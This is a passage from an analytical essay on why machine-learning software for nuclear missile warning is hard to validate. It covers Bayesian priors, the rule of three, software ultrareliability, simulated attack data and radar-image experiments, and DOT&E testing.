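Barrett and colleagues needed the probability that leaders would launch in response to mistaken signs of attack during a crisis. They found no applicable historical cases, so they treated every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. With this and other uncertain inputs, their 90% range for the yearly probability that the United States and Russia start a nuclear war by mistake runs from 0.0002 to 0.07, a factor of 350.

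A higher prior also makes the detection rate more important, because leaders may take comfort when the software reports nothing. Suppose the prior is 10% and the software does not flag the event. The remaining probability of an attack is about 0.1% if the software detects 99% of attacks, but about 5% if it detects only half. Without real attacks, engineers cannot show which detection rate is closer to the truth.

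### Working with an uncertain prior

Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck, two American risk analysts, studied this problem for the US command system in the 1990s. In *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, they treat probability as a degree of belief, so an analyst can assign one to an event that has never happened. They accept that these probabilities may be "fuzzy" because there is so little evidence behind them, which raises the question of how to include that uncertainty and still reason consistently.

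In this method, the analyst starts with several hypotheses about the situation, each with its own probability of attack. When an alarm sounds, the analyst first revises the probability of each hypothesis and then the probability of attack under each one.

Suppose an analyst is 95% confident that the other side has no plans to attack. If so, the prior probability that an ambiguous event is an attack is 1 in 80,000. The analyst gives the remaining 5% to the hypothesis that the other side is preparing a strike, which would make the prior 1 in 10. The software from the example then raises an alarm. An alarm is about 100 times as likely if the other side is preparing a strike, so the probability of that hypothesis rises from 5% to about 84%. The overall probability that the event is an attack is then about 83%.

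This is better than pretending to know a single prior because it makes the analyst's assumptions explicit, but they are no easier to check. If the analyst had given the hostile hypothesis a probability of 1% instead of 5%, the probability of attack would be about 50%, and at 0.1% it would be about 10%. The result depends largely on a small suspicion that the analyst might find hard to quantify.

Paté-Cornell and Fischbeck also ask how much this second layer of uncertainty should matter to a rational decision-maker. It arguably should not matter when leaders must decide immediately, since a fuzzy 83% and a firm 83% imply the same odds. But new information can change a fuzzy estimate much more than a firm one. In 1995, for instance, satellites detected no launches from the American missile fields, which was evidence against a large attack. Leaders with a fuzzy estimate therefore have more reason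 to wait for further evidence, such as a report from a second kind of sensor, if they have time.

### When one error is worse than the other

How credible an alarm needs to be depends on what leaders intend to do about it. Let q be the probability that the alarm is true. Doing nothing risks the cost of a missed attack, with probability q, and acting risks the cost of a mistaken response, with probability 1 − q. Acting has the lower expected cost when

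q > cost of a mistaken response / (cost of a mistaken response + cost of a missed attack)

If acting on a false alarm is as bad as missing an attack, the threshold for acting is a 50% probability of attack. If missing an attack is 1,000 times worse, the threshold is about 0.1%, so an alarm with 1.2% credibility is enough. The second case roughly describes sending bomber crews to their aircraft, which does little harm and is easy to reverse. Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers, sent crews to their aircraft on 3 June 1980, and Hart and Goldwater thought this was prudent even though the data were wrong.

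Launching missiles is different because nobody can call them back. If a mistaken launch is 99 times worse than waiting, an alarm must be 99% credible, which requires the false alarm rate of 1 in 8 million. If a mistaken launch is 999 times worse, the required rate is about 1 in 80 million. Someone who most fears losing the missiles in their silos would choose a lower credibility threshold than someone who thinks a mistaken launch would start an unintended nuclear war, and data on software cannot settle that disagreement.

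The consequences of false alarms and missed attacks also affect where engineers set the software's own threshold because, as Marsh points out, reducing one error increases the other for a given set of sensors. Better sensors could reduce both.

Standley and colleagues included the harm from both errors in a test of whether to act on a warning. They set the detection rate to one, reasoning that most detection systems come close to it. This is an assumption for nuclear attack, but it makes little difference to their main result, which depends on the false alarm rate. They concluded that no achievable false alarm rate could justify launching on warning if the scale of the retaliation had no limit. On their figures, a launch could be rational if the sensors showed that the attack was small enough to put an upper bound on the deaths.

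Unequal costs can also justify a warning when an attack is improbable. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, applied a Bayesian model to the ten days before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. American analysts had lost track of the Japanese aircraft carriers, whose radios had gone silent, and some reported no sign of movement. Blum and Paté-Cornell argue that the silence was itself evidence, because a fleet approaching Hawaii would be expected to keep quiet. They found that any particular attack was fairly unlikely, but that the consequences were serious enough that the calculation would have been useful to commanders.

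The exercise also shows how much judgment such a model requires. One part of it would have needed about 776 subjective probabilities if the two researchers had not found a rule to generate most of them. They also assume that the crisis will eventually come, so an alert can be premature but never false. That assumption is reasonable for a war that was about to start, but it would be a poor one for nuclear warning, where all 999 possible threats between 1977 and 1983 turned out to be harmless.

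## How much testing would be enough for an event that has never happened

In a calm year, an alarm from the example's software is 99% likely to be real only if the false alarm rate is no higher than about 1 in 8 million. Engineers could in principle demonstrate that rate by testing the software on enough harmless events, but they could not demonstrate the detection rate this way. A short calculation shows how much testing each rate would take.

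### The rule of three

Suppose the software has judged n harmless events and got every one right. The false alarm rate may still not be zero, because a rare error might not have come up yet. If the true rate is F and the events are independent of each other, the probability of n right answers in a row is (1 − F)^n. Statisticians usually look for the value of F at which such a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

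(1 − F)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − F) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When F is small, ln(1 − F) is nearly −F, so F is about 3/n, and n trials without an error give 95% confidence that the error rate is below that. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who reported that none of their patients had died. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can be 95% confident only that the death rate is below about 3%.

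For warning software that judges 80 ambiguous events a year, the rule gives these figures:

| False alarm rate to demonstrate | Error-free events needed | Years at 80 events a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 38 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 3,750 |
| 1 in 8 million | 24 million | 300,000 |

The example assumes one attack in 1,000 years. For 99% of alarms to be true, the software can raise only one false alarm in about 100,000 years. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 300,000 years of testing without a false alarm. Screening more events per year would not shorten that time. If the software screened 1,600 events a year, test cases would arrive 20 times faster, but each event would be 20 times less likely to be an attack, so the false alarm rate per event would have to be 20 times lower.

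The requirement is much looser in a crisis. If the prior probability of an attack is 10%, a false alarm rate of about 1 in 900 makes an alarm 99% likely to be real, and 2,700 error-free events would demonstrate that rate. Collecting that many events would take 34 years at the usual pace, but they would have to come from crises, when the false alarm rate may be different.

The historical record falls far short of this. There were 999 possible-threat conferences and no missile attack conference. By the rule of three, that means only that people and machines together let a harmless event reach a missile attack conference less than about once in 330 times. If the true rate were close to that limit, an alarm at that level would be real only about 0.4% of the time in the example.

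The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and that the system stays the same. The two false alerts of June 1980 were not independent, because the same faulty circuit caused both. If engineers retrain the software after a mistake, they have a new system, and strictly speaking its error-free record begins on the day they install it.

### An upper limit is not an estimate

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) show in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that an upper limit can be an incautious figure to give a decision-maker. They became interested in the problem because Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder she tested positive for affected about 1 baby in 250,000.

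If the false positive rate was zero, as the record showed, the baby certainly had the disorder. If it was the upper limit from the rule of three, the probability was only about 2%. Winkler and colleagues preferred to start from what medical experts believed about the test, which was roughly equivalent to having seen one false positive in 1,000 tests. Adding the 13,000 negatives gave a false positive rate of 1 in 14,000 and a 5% probability of disease. Using the upper limit was a cautious way to judge the test, but it made the diagnosis look less likely than the evidence warranted.

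The 999 conferences present the same difficulty. A false alarm rate of zero would make the first alarm certain to be true, while the upper limit on that rate gives it a 0.4% chance of being true. One could instead start with a prior that expresses no opinion about the false alarm rate, but there are several. The most common, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, gives the alarm a 1.2% chance of being true in the example, and a well-known alternative gives it 2.4%. Winkler and colleagues found the same sensitivity to the choice of prior in medical data, and concluded that priors of this kind are not really neutral when an event has never occurred. They advise using all available knowledge and reporting the whole range of uncertainty. In nuclear warning, that knowledge would include how the sensors work and how earlier software failed.

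### The detection rate has no test cases

Measuring how often software misses attacks requires attacks to test it on. To show with 95% confidence that it detects at least 99% of them, engineers would need about 300 real attacks and no misses. If the software detects each attack with probability p, its chance of detecting all n attacks is pⁿ. With no attacks, that chance is 1 whatever p is, so the record fits software that misses every attack as well as software that misses none. A Bayesian analysis has the same problem, because without data the estimate after testing is the same as the estimate before.

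Launch detection software, unlike software for detecting nuclear attacks, can be tested on real events. Northrop Grumman's false-track software discarded no real event in a study of more than 100,000 tracks. If about 1 track in 1,200 was real, as the Space Force's ratio suggests, the study included about 83 real events, and the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3.6% on the miss rate. That is not very reassuring for a missile warning system, but the Space Force can improve the estimate by running the software on more launches.

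One way around the shortage of attack data is to train software only on normal data and have it flag whatever doesn't fit. Dahm, Theos and colleagues (2025) did this for a research reactor at Purdue University in *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework*. Their neural networks predicted the reactor's next sensor readings from the previous ones, and a second program looked for differences between the predicted and actual readings that might mean someone was feeding in false data. The system detected false data with more than 93% accuracy and under 1% false positives.

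Those are good results, but they concern replay attacks, in which an intruder substitutes recorded signals for live ones. Dahm and colleagues write that for earlier methods the lack of real attack data makes it impossible to validate performance, "especially the false negative rates". A version for missile warning would also only detect unusual events, while leaders need to know whether an attack is under way. The Norwegian rocket of 1995 was highly unusual, so software of this kind should have flagged it, even though it was harmless.

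### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers who build flight controls met this problem decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers software that must fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. Software that just met this limit would run for about 10 billion hours between failures, so testers running one copy would wait 1.1 million years on average to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years.

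The false alarm rate in the nuclear example is about as demanding. One false alarm in 100,000 years is roughly one in 900 million hours, well inside the range that Butler and Finelli call "ultrareliability".

They then examined two shortcuts. The first is to find and fix errors one by one, fit a curve to the falling failure rate, and extrapolate. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. By extrapolation, the program would have met the flight standard after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd error would have taken about 340,000 years. Retraining a machine learning model on its mistakes is much the same procedure, and a round of retraining isn't guaranteed to improve the model. Even in ordinary software, fixes often introduce new errors. *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987) cites an estimate that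 20 to 50% of them do.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and take a majority vote. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment with 27 versions and a million inputs, versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli point out that tests can refute independence but can never confirm it at failure rates this low. A voting system might run for a century without a joint failure even if its true failure rate was hundreds of times higher than the calculation implied. Machine learning models trained on the same recorded tracks seem even more likely to share mistakes than programs written by different teams.

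Testing can measure very high reliability in one case, when a system receives few inputs and each test runs quickly, but it still requires inputs with known answers. For a program that receives one input a day, with tests that take a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that 1.3 years of testing would be enough. Warning software that judges 80 events a year fits this case, and at a tenth of a second each it could process 24 million events in four weeks. Because only 80 real events arrive each year, engineers would have to invent nearly all of the 24 million.

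The software researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar limit in 1993 by Bayesian reasoning. If an observer starts with no view about a system's failure rate and then sees it run for t hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another s hours without failing is t / (t + s). When s equals t, this is one half, so after thirty years without a failure there is only an even chance of another thirty. Any stronger claim needs evidence from outside the test, such as knowledge of how engineers built the system. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, a later paper by Littlewood, concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest".

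*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but accepts that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

### Reactors, aircraft and older warning systems

People nevertheless trust machines to cope with events that nobody has observed. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation, although no regulator has watched a reactor for that long. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) describes how regulators learned to estimate such figures. Starting with a major study in 1975, they diagrammed the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident and combined the probabilities of the steps.

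This works reasonably well for pumps and valves, because engineers can test each part separately and the parts obey known physics. Parnas (1985) explains more generally in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* that in most traditional engineering, small changes in the inputs produce small changes in the outputs, so tests at a few points are informative about the points in between. Software has an enormous number of separate states and lacks this smoothness, so a program can be right in two nearly identical cases and wrong in a third.

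Part of missile warning has the same advantage as a reactor, because the equations that predict a missile's impact point are as accurate for an attack as for a test, but equations of motion don't describe an enemy's intentions.

Aircraft are a harder comparison, because they too depend on software. Butler and Finelli thought that engineers could not feasibly prove that flight software met the required standard. Engineers would have to accept a weaker standard or give up on showing by experiment that the software met it. Passengers' trust in flight software therefore rests partly on careful development and partly on experience, since every flight tests the software on its real task and investigators examine the crashes. Parnas, who had worked on software for military aircraft, notes that even minor changes to it require ground tests and then flight tests that come close to battle conditions.

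Older warning systems have never faced a real attack either, which complicates the argument against machine learning. In *Predicting system reliability* (1991), a post to an internet forum on computer risks, a contributor named henry made the same point about every complex system for fighting nuclear wars, including those that had supposedly kept the peace for forty years. The record of hand-written rules is not especially reassuring. On 5 October 1960, according to Borning, NORAD's warning system reported a massive Soviet missile attack with 99.9% certainty. A radar in Greenland had detected the rising moon, which nobody had considered when specifying how the system should behave.

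Parnas applied the untestability argument to software in general. In 1985 he resigned from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. The shield's software would have had to warn of an attack and identify its source, among other things. Parnas objected that nobody could test the software under realistic conditions before its first use, and that an enemy could change the characteristics of its missiles on the day of battle. Some computer scientists replied that no law of computer science prevents software from being reliable merely because nobody can test it in wartime. That is true, but it is unclear how anyone would know that a particular program was reliable.

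Hand-written rules still have one advantage, which is that engineers can inspect them. Lin observes that an advanced machine learning system stores its knowledge in a vast set of numbers, from which people generally cannot extract an intelligible rule. After the moonrise, engineers could find the missing case and understand why the system had failed. If a large trained model had made the same mistake, they could have retrained it on moonrises, but would have had less idea what else it might confuse with a missile. The advantage shrinks if the model is small or the rulebook is huge. Parnas distrusted programs that accumulate rules of thumb even more than badly structured ordinary programs, because the behaviour of rule-of-thumb programs is hard to predict.

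Defenders of the older systems can therefore point to rules that people can inspect and a long record of harmless events. This evidence is weaker than validation but better than a test score alone. Anyone who wants to replace these systems with a trained model would have to show what the model offers in exchange.

### A numerical safety target

Saltini and Pan want nuclear powers to borrow the reactor regulators' method by agreeing on a result and letting each country decide how to achieve it. One possible target they suggest is a risk of accidental nuclear launch below 1 in 10 million a year. They prefer this to a promise to keep a human in the loop, which they argue gives a false sense of security because people may trust a faulty system or have no time to check it.

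They suggest using an event tree to check whether a system meets the target. The tree might start with software falsely reporting a threat. Its branches would cover whether another system corrects the data, whether operators check the source, and whether the false report leads to a recommendation to strike. The risk from that starting point is the probability that every safeguard fails.

In an invented example, the software produces a serious false warning once in ten years, and other systems, operators and leaders would each fail to stop one such warning in 100. The risk of a mistaken launch is then 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10 million a year, right at the limit. Engineers could measure the software's error rate and perhaps that of the other systems, but nobody can measure how often leaders would act on a false warning in a crisis. If tension led operators and leaders each to accept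 half of the false warnings that reached them, the risk would be 1 in 4,000 a year, 2,500 times as high.

Multiplying probabilities in this way is also valid only if each one is conditional on the failures before it, because data that mislead the software may well mislead the operator too. Butler and Finelli found the same problem with voting programs. Testing the whole system directly is hopeless, since by the rule of three it would take 30 million years without an accidental launch.

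Saltini and Pan acknowledge much of this. They write that the method has trouble with human and organisational failures, that countries may find it infeasible to quantify the risk, and that even the lowest achievable risk might be unacceptable. They think the exercise would still be worthwhile because it would show that simple promises about human control are inadequate. That seems right, because an event tree forces officials to write down their assumptions, and they can use it to rule out a design whose measurable errors already exceed the limit.

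The target covers accidental launches but not missed attacks, so software that never raised an alarm would meet it. Meeting the target therefore would not show whether the software could recognise an attack.

### General-purpose models

Most of the argument so far concerns software trained on examples of one task, but the general-purpose language models of 2026 can reason about new situations using what they have learned about physics, military doctrine and history. Given the radar track of the Norwegian rocket, the launch notice that Moscow mislaid and the fact that American missile fields were quiet, such a model might well conclude that the rocket was harmless. On this view, a model, like an experienced officer, needs no examples of nuclear attack.

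This objection weakens the premise that software can only recognise what resembles its training data, but it does not supply the evidence that validation requires. A model may be able to recognise an attack, but a government that wants to rely on it needs to know how often it would be wrong, and the model's skill at other tasks is only indirect evidence of that. Someone can check a program the model writes by running it, but the only sure way to check its report of an attack is to wait and see whether warheads arrive.

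Testing the model on past false alarms would not be enough to validate it, because its training data probably includes accounts of them. Lin notes that developers train large language models on much of the text readily available on the internet. Borning's account of the June 1980 alert, which gives the time at which the missiles appeared on the screens, is on a public website, and there are many other accounts. If a model correctly dismissed the June 1980 data, its answer would not show whether it had analysed the data or recognised the incident. Changing the dates and place names would help a little, but the model might still recognise the pattern of events.

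The famous cases were also all false alarms, so a model that called every alarm false would get all of them right and miss every attack.

Secret records would make a better test, since few of the 999 conferences are likely to appear in any public text. If the military has kept the sensor data from them, it could run a model on that data and count the false alarms. Even if there were none, the test would only show that the false alarm rate is below about 1 in 330, and the detection rate would remain unknown.

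The comparison with an experienced officer is partly fair, since no officer has judged a real nuclear attack either, and it supports giving a model's opinion some weight as advice. But every copy of a model is likely to make the same mistake, while different officers make somewhat different ones. Developers also replace their models often, whereas an officer's habits change slowly, and each new version starts without a track record.

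## Simulated attacks as training and test data

Engineers have to simulate nuclear attacks to get data for training or testing software. Hruby and Miller think that developers of AI for nuclear weapons systems will have to simulate some of their data, including data on failures of the warning system itself, which are so rare that few records exist. Whether simulated data can substitute for real data depends on how engineers produce them.

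### Building an attack step by step

To simulate an attack, someone first writes a scenario that sets how many missiles the enemy fires, from which silos and submarines, in what order and at which targets. The rest is calculation, mostly using well-understood physics.

A program works out what a warning satellite would detect. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026) contains a simple version of this step, which starts from an assumed plume brightness of 10 million watts per steradian (a unit of solid angle). The signal weakens with the square of the distance, about 35,800 km for a satellite in high orbit:

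10⁷ / (3.58 × 10⁷)² ≈ 7.8 × 10⁻⁹ watts per square metre

The sensor's assumed noise is equivalent to 10⁻¹⁴ watts per square metre. The missile is therefore 780,000 times brighter than the noise, and the satellite is practically certain to detect it. A tenfold error in the assumed brightness would not change that conclusion. But the calculation uses only those three numbers and leaves out clouds and the sunlight they reflect. A simulator needs much more accurate figures to imitate one type of missile closely enough to distinguish it from another.

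The program then calculates each missile's path from the equations of motion, and the radar echo from each object along the way. In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) explain how radar echoes are simulated for ground vehicles. Several of them work at Scalian, a company that develops radar simulators for the French defence ministry. Exact simulation of radar waves is too slow to produce large sets of images, so their simulators approximate the waves as rays that bounce off a 3D model. This gives an ideal image, which the simulators blur to the resolution of the real radar and overlay with its receiver noise. Camus and colleagues found the results hard to tell from real images by eye.

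Finally, the program attaches the correct label to each example. This takes no extra work, and the label is never in doubt, unlike the cause of the Oregon radar report of October 1979.

| Part of the simulated attack | What real data can check | What engineers must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Motor heat | Infrared records of test and space launches | Brightness of missiles nobody has observed in flight |
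| Flight path | Tracks and impact points of tests | The enemy's choice of targets, and how gliders manoeuvre |
| Radar echo | Echoes from a country's own test missiles and from satellites | The enemy's decoys |
| Sensor noise | Everyday recordings from the same sensors | Noise under jamming, or after a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere |
| Scenario | Nothing | Scale, timing, and which sensors the enemy destroys first |

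The scenario is what makes simulated data represent an attack, and there has been no real nuclear missile attack to compare it with. An enemy might fire 2,000 missiles within minutes, or might start with a few aimed at the radars, in which case much of the attack would appear to analysts as missing data. Scenario writers base their guesses on intelligence reports and their own side's war plans. The guesses may be good, but the writers can't check them.

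### What a test on simulated data measures

Suppose engineers use one program to generate a million simulated attacks, then train software on most of them and test it on the rest. If the scenario writers assumed that every radar keeps working for the first ten minutes, neither the training data nor the test data will include an earlier radar failure. The software could get a perfect score and still fail in a real attack that disables a radar in those ten minutes.

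A bigger test does not solve this. Let w be the share of possible real attacks that differ in some important way from anything the simulator produces. The real detection rate is then

D = (1 − w) × d₁ + w × d₂

where d₁ is the detection rate on attacks like the simulated ones and d₂ is the rate on the others. Testing on simulated data measures only d₁. Suppose that w is 20% and that the software catches half of the unfamiliar attacks. By the rule of three, 300 simulated attacks without a miss show that d₁ is at least 99%, which makes D at least 89%. Three million simulated attacks without a miss would raise that to 90%. Nobody can measure w or d₂. Officials can formally approve a simulator for a stated purpose, but they have no recorded attack to compare it with either.

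The software may also learn to recognise simulated data rather than attacks. Training it to tell attacks from harmless events requires examples of both, and the natural choice is to use real recordings for the harmless events and simulated data for the attacks. But simulated sensor noise differs slightly from real noise, so the software could separate the two groups perfectly by recognising the simulator's noise. It would then pass every test that used the same mixture, but it might classify a real attack as harmless because the noise would be real.

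Machine learning researchers call this kind of trick a shortcut, and it is common in related work. *Rethinking Representations for Cross-Domain Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) warns that software for spotting small infrared targets is prone to "domain-specific shortcut patterns", and that most methods assume the training and test data come from the same distribution. Shortcuts can also occur when all the data is real. In MSTAR, a widely used American collection of radar images, the vehicles stood in the same places in the training and test images, so software could have identified a vehicle partly from the field around it.

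Engineers can remove the noise shortcut by using the same kind of data for attacks and harmless events, for example by rearranging recorded launches into an invented attack. The only remaining differences would then be those the scenario writers put in, such as the number of missiles and their direction. The software would learn the writers' definition of an attack, which a hand-written rule might express just as well and more clearly.

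### Experiments on simulated and measured radar images

There seem to be no public experiments on how well software trained on simulated missile attacks handles real warning data. The closest evidence comes from synthetic aperture radar, in which a moving antenna builds up an image of the ground. Military researchers want software to recognise vehicles in these images, but they rarely have enough real ones to work with. Recognising vehicles is a different task from assessing an attack, but researchers have both simulated and real images, so they can measure the gap between the two.

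*The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* describes a collection that the US Air Force Research Laboratory released in 2019. It pairs real radar images of ten types of military vehicle with simulated images of the same vehicles from the same angles. The radar's wavelength was only about 3 cm, so to make the images match, the laboratory's engineers used photographs and field notes to set hatches and equipment in the 3D models to their positions when the real images were taken. They still had to assume flat, empty ground and vehicles without dents or dirt. Software trained on real images was almost always right about other real images, but software trained only on simulated images had a "dramatic performance hit" on real ones.

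Other researchers then found training methods that raised accuracy on the real SAMPLE images from 64% to 91%. Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022), in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, suspected that these methods succeeded because the simulated images matched the real ones unusually closely. The SAMPLE images had been shifted so that each real vehicle lined up with its simulated counterpart, which requires already knowing what the vehicle is.

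Camus and colleagues undid the shift and added real images of two of the vehicles with different equipment. The best of the ten methods then scored 49%. Next they trained the same methods on images simulated from 3D models they had found on the internet, and tested them on real images taken from all directions. The method that had scored 91% now scored 20%, while guessing would score about 10%. The 3D models differed fairly little from the real vehicles. One truck's model was 40 cm too long and lacked a winch, and a bulldozer's had its blade in the wrong position. Training had gone smoothly every time, and Camus and colleagues point out that nobody could have detected the failure before testing on real images.

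### Varying the simulation and adding real data

Engineers can vary everything they are unsure about in the simulations, and the real case may then fall within the range. Camus and colleagues did this in 2022 by randomly changing the radar's resolution, the brightness of the ground, the receiver noise and the vehicle's position in each training image. They also made small changes to the images, calculated to mislead the software. Accuracy on real images rose to 75%.

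Good simulated data can be better for training than a narrow set of real data. Software trained on real images of one version of the T-72 tank recognised other versions 72% of the time, while software trained on varied simulations recognised T-72s 77% of the time.

In 2025, Camus and colleagues used the same 3D models and training method with two simulators. They scored 80.6% with one, 86.4% with the other, and 87.9% when they trained on data from both. The simulators use the same approximate physics and differ mainly in how they find and calculate reflections.

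*Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (Camus, Monteux and colleagues, 2026) examines one detail of simulated radar images, the waves that bounce between a vehicle and the ground. Accuracy on real images was 78% when the training simulations left out these reflections, 79% with perfectly flat ground and up to 86% with rough ground. Training on nine kinds of rough ground at once gave 87%, so engineers did not need to know which kind was right. The same approach scored about 94% on simulated test images, even though the researchers had altered them to imitate the differences between simulated and real images. The error rate on real images was therefore about twice what the simulated test suggested.

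Real images also guided these improvements. Camus and colleagues chose how finely to simulate the radar waves partly by checking which setting scored best on real images. In 2025 they concluded that real measurements seem more useful for adjusting a simulator and validating the software than for training the software. Engineers can adjust a launch-detection simulator against recorded launches, but they have no real attack data for adjusting an attack-assessment simulator.

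Mixing real data into the training set is even more effective. Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025), in *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, trained software on simulated images and added up to 250 real ones. With no real images it identified 43% of the vehicles it had trained on, and with 250 it identified 86%. Averaging the outputs of 25 models raised the 86% to 92% but lowered the 43% to 35%, because models trained only on simulated images made poor guesses and averaging reinforced them.

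Flynn and colleagues also tested whether the software could detect that a vehicle was a type it had not been trained on, which is closer to the problem of an unfamiliar attack. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the 25 models scored 0.80 without real images and 0.95 with them. But the 250 real images covered 13 types of vehicle, or about 19 images of each, and the equivalent for attack assessment would be about 19 recorded nuclear attacks.

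Results are similar for infrared images, which are closer to what a warning satellite records. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) reports tests of software that finds vehicles in infrared drone images, in two settings that were new to it. Real infrared images from the new settings raised its score by 16.7 and 26.7 points. Ordinary photographs of the same places, converted to greyscale, raised it by 8.5 and 8.1. The converted photographs therefore gave about half the benefit of real infrared images in the first setting and less than a third in the second, where the real images helped more. A nuclear attack would probably differ from any existing recording much more than one drone flight differs from another.

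For missile warning, the best available data is probably a mixture of real launches and real sensor noise placed in a wide range of invented scenarios. Engineers could use it to show that software can count and track hundreds of missiles at once, which they can't test with any recorded event. They could also use it to reject bad software, since a program that fails to detect a simulated attack of 1,000 missiles is unlikely to do better on a real one. Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it, because engineers can vary only what they think of varying. They can try every number of missiles from one to 2,000, but they have no record of which of those attacks are likely or what else would happen at the same time.

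### A simulated attack on the live system

On 9 November 1979 a simulated attack reached the American warning system and people had to decide whether it was real. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD was testing software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow passed into the regular warning display. The same display appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* describes the usual story, that someone loaded a training tape into a live computer, as a distortion.

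According to Robert Gates, later the secretary of defense, Odom telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to say that the Soviet Union had launched about 250 missiles. Brzezinski knew that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, and asked for confirmation first. Odom called back to say the number was 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, Odom called again to say that other warning systems were reporting no launches. By then ten fighters had taken off, as had the president's airborne command post, without him aboard. NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that almost from the start they had seen "a very high probability" that the warning was false. If so, their doubts were slow to reach Brzezinski.

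Lin thinks this incident would have fooled an AI because a realistic exercise reproduces all the sensor data of a real attack. Spotting the mistake therefore takes someone who can look outside the data. Lin worries that the AI would give leaders false confidence.

Lin's conclusion would hold for any software, and for any analyst, if an exercise fed consistent false data into every sensor channel at once. Someone would then have to know that an exercise was under way, or call a radar station to ask. The exercise on 9 November did not go that far, because the simulated data entered at NORAD's computers and did not affect the sensors.

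Machine learning adds a difficulty that Lin does not discuss. Software trained on simulated attacks learns to classify simulator data as an attack. A leaked exercise might resemble the training examples more closely than a real attack would, and so might receive a higher score. Engineers could mark all exercise data, but they would have to remove the mark from the training examples, or the software might learn to treat it as the sign of an attack. If exercise data then leaked without the mark, perhaps because of a fault, they would look just like the training examples.

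Engineers don't know exactly what happened in the 1979 failure, so they would struggle to train software to recognise a similar one. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the Air Force chief of staff that four months of investigation and testing had failed to reproduce the precise fault, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Hruby and Miller want simulated failures to be complete and accurate, which is difficult to achieve for a fault that the equipment's owners could not reproduce.

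NORAD responded by keeping simulated attacks away from the live computers. Its officers had asked for a separate test system before the incident, but their superiors had refused for lack of money. Afterwards NORAD got a test site for $16 million, and GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) concluded that this type of false alert should not recur. Developers of machine learning software could use such a site to run simulated attacks safely. To find out how the software performs with real sensors, they would also have to feed it a copy of the live data, which contain many launches and faults but no attacks.

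## What military testing can certify

An armed service has to decide that a new warning system works before putting it into use. The American process is the best documented, because the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E (for Director, Operational Test and Evaluation), has published a summary of its findings every year. These summaries mostly cover missile defence, which tries to shoot missiles down. But missile defence uses the same early-warning radars and satellites as nuclear warning, and its testers face many of the same problems.

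### How a new radar gets approved

Testing has two main stages. In developmental testing, the agency building a system checks that it meets its specification, often one part at a time. In operational testing, military crews use the system in conditions as close to war as testers can manage, and a separate organisation judges the results. Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to oversee operational testing, after weapons such as the M16 rifle had failed in combat. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reports that Congress added live-fire testing to the office's duties in 1986, after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley armoured vehicle.

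The Long Range Discrimination Radar, built to tell warheads from the objects around them, went through most of this process in fiscal year 2025. DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, a chapter of the office's report for that year, lists the steps. Testers first checked how well the radar and its command network would withstand a cyber attack. In June 2025 the Missile Defense Agency, which develops American missile defenses, flew a target that imitated an intercontinental missile. The radar found and tracked it and passed the data to the interceptor system, which simulated an interception. In August the agency tested the radar's new functions on the ground by feeding simulated inputs to real equipment. The Space Force then expected to accept the radar for operations within months.

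This is good evidence that the radar can track an intercontinental missile. The chapter lists 22 test events for the year. About ten involved live missiles or targets in flight, and the rest were ground tests, cyber tests, simulations and one exercise in tracking objects in orbit. Only three of the flights used an intercontinental missile or a target that imitated one.

The closest thing to an approval of warning software was an operational test of the early-warning radar at Clear, Alaska, in April and May 2025. The Space Force had upgraded the way the radar classifies objects, and its testers ran the test by simulation. DOT&E approved the test plan but did not observe the test. The chapter does not describe the classification method or give any results.

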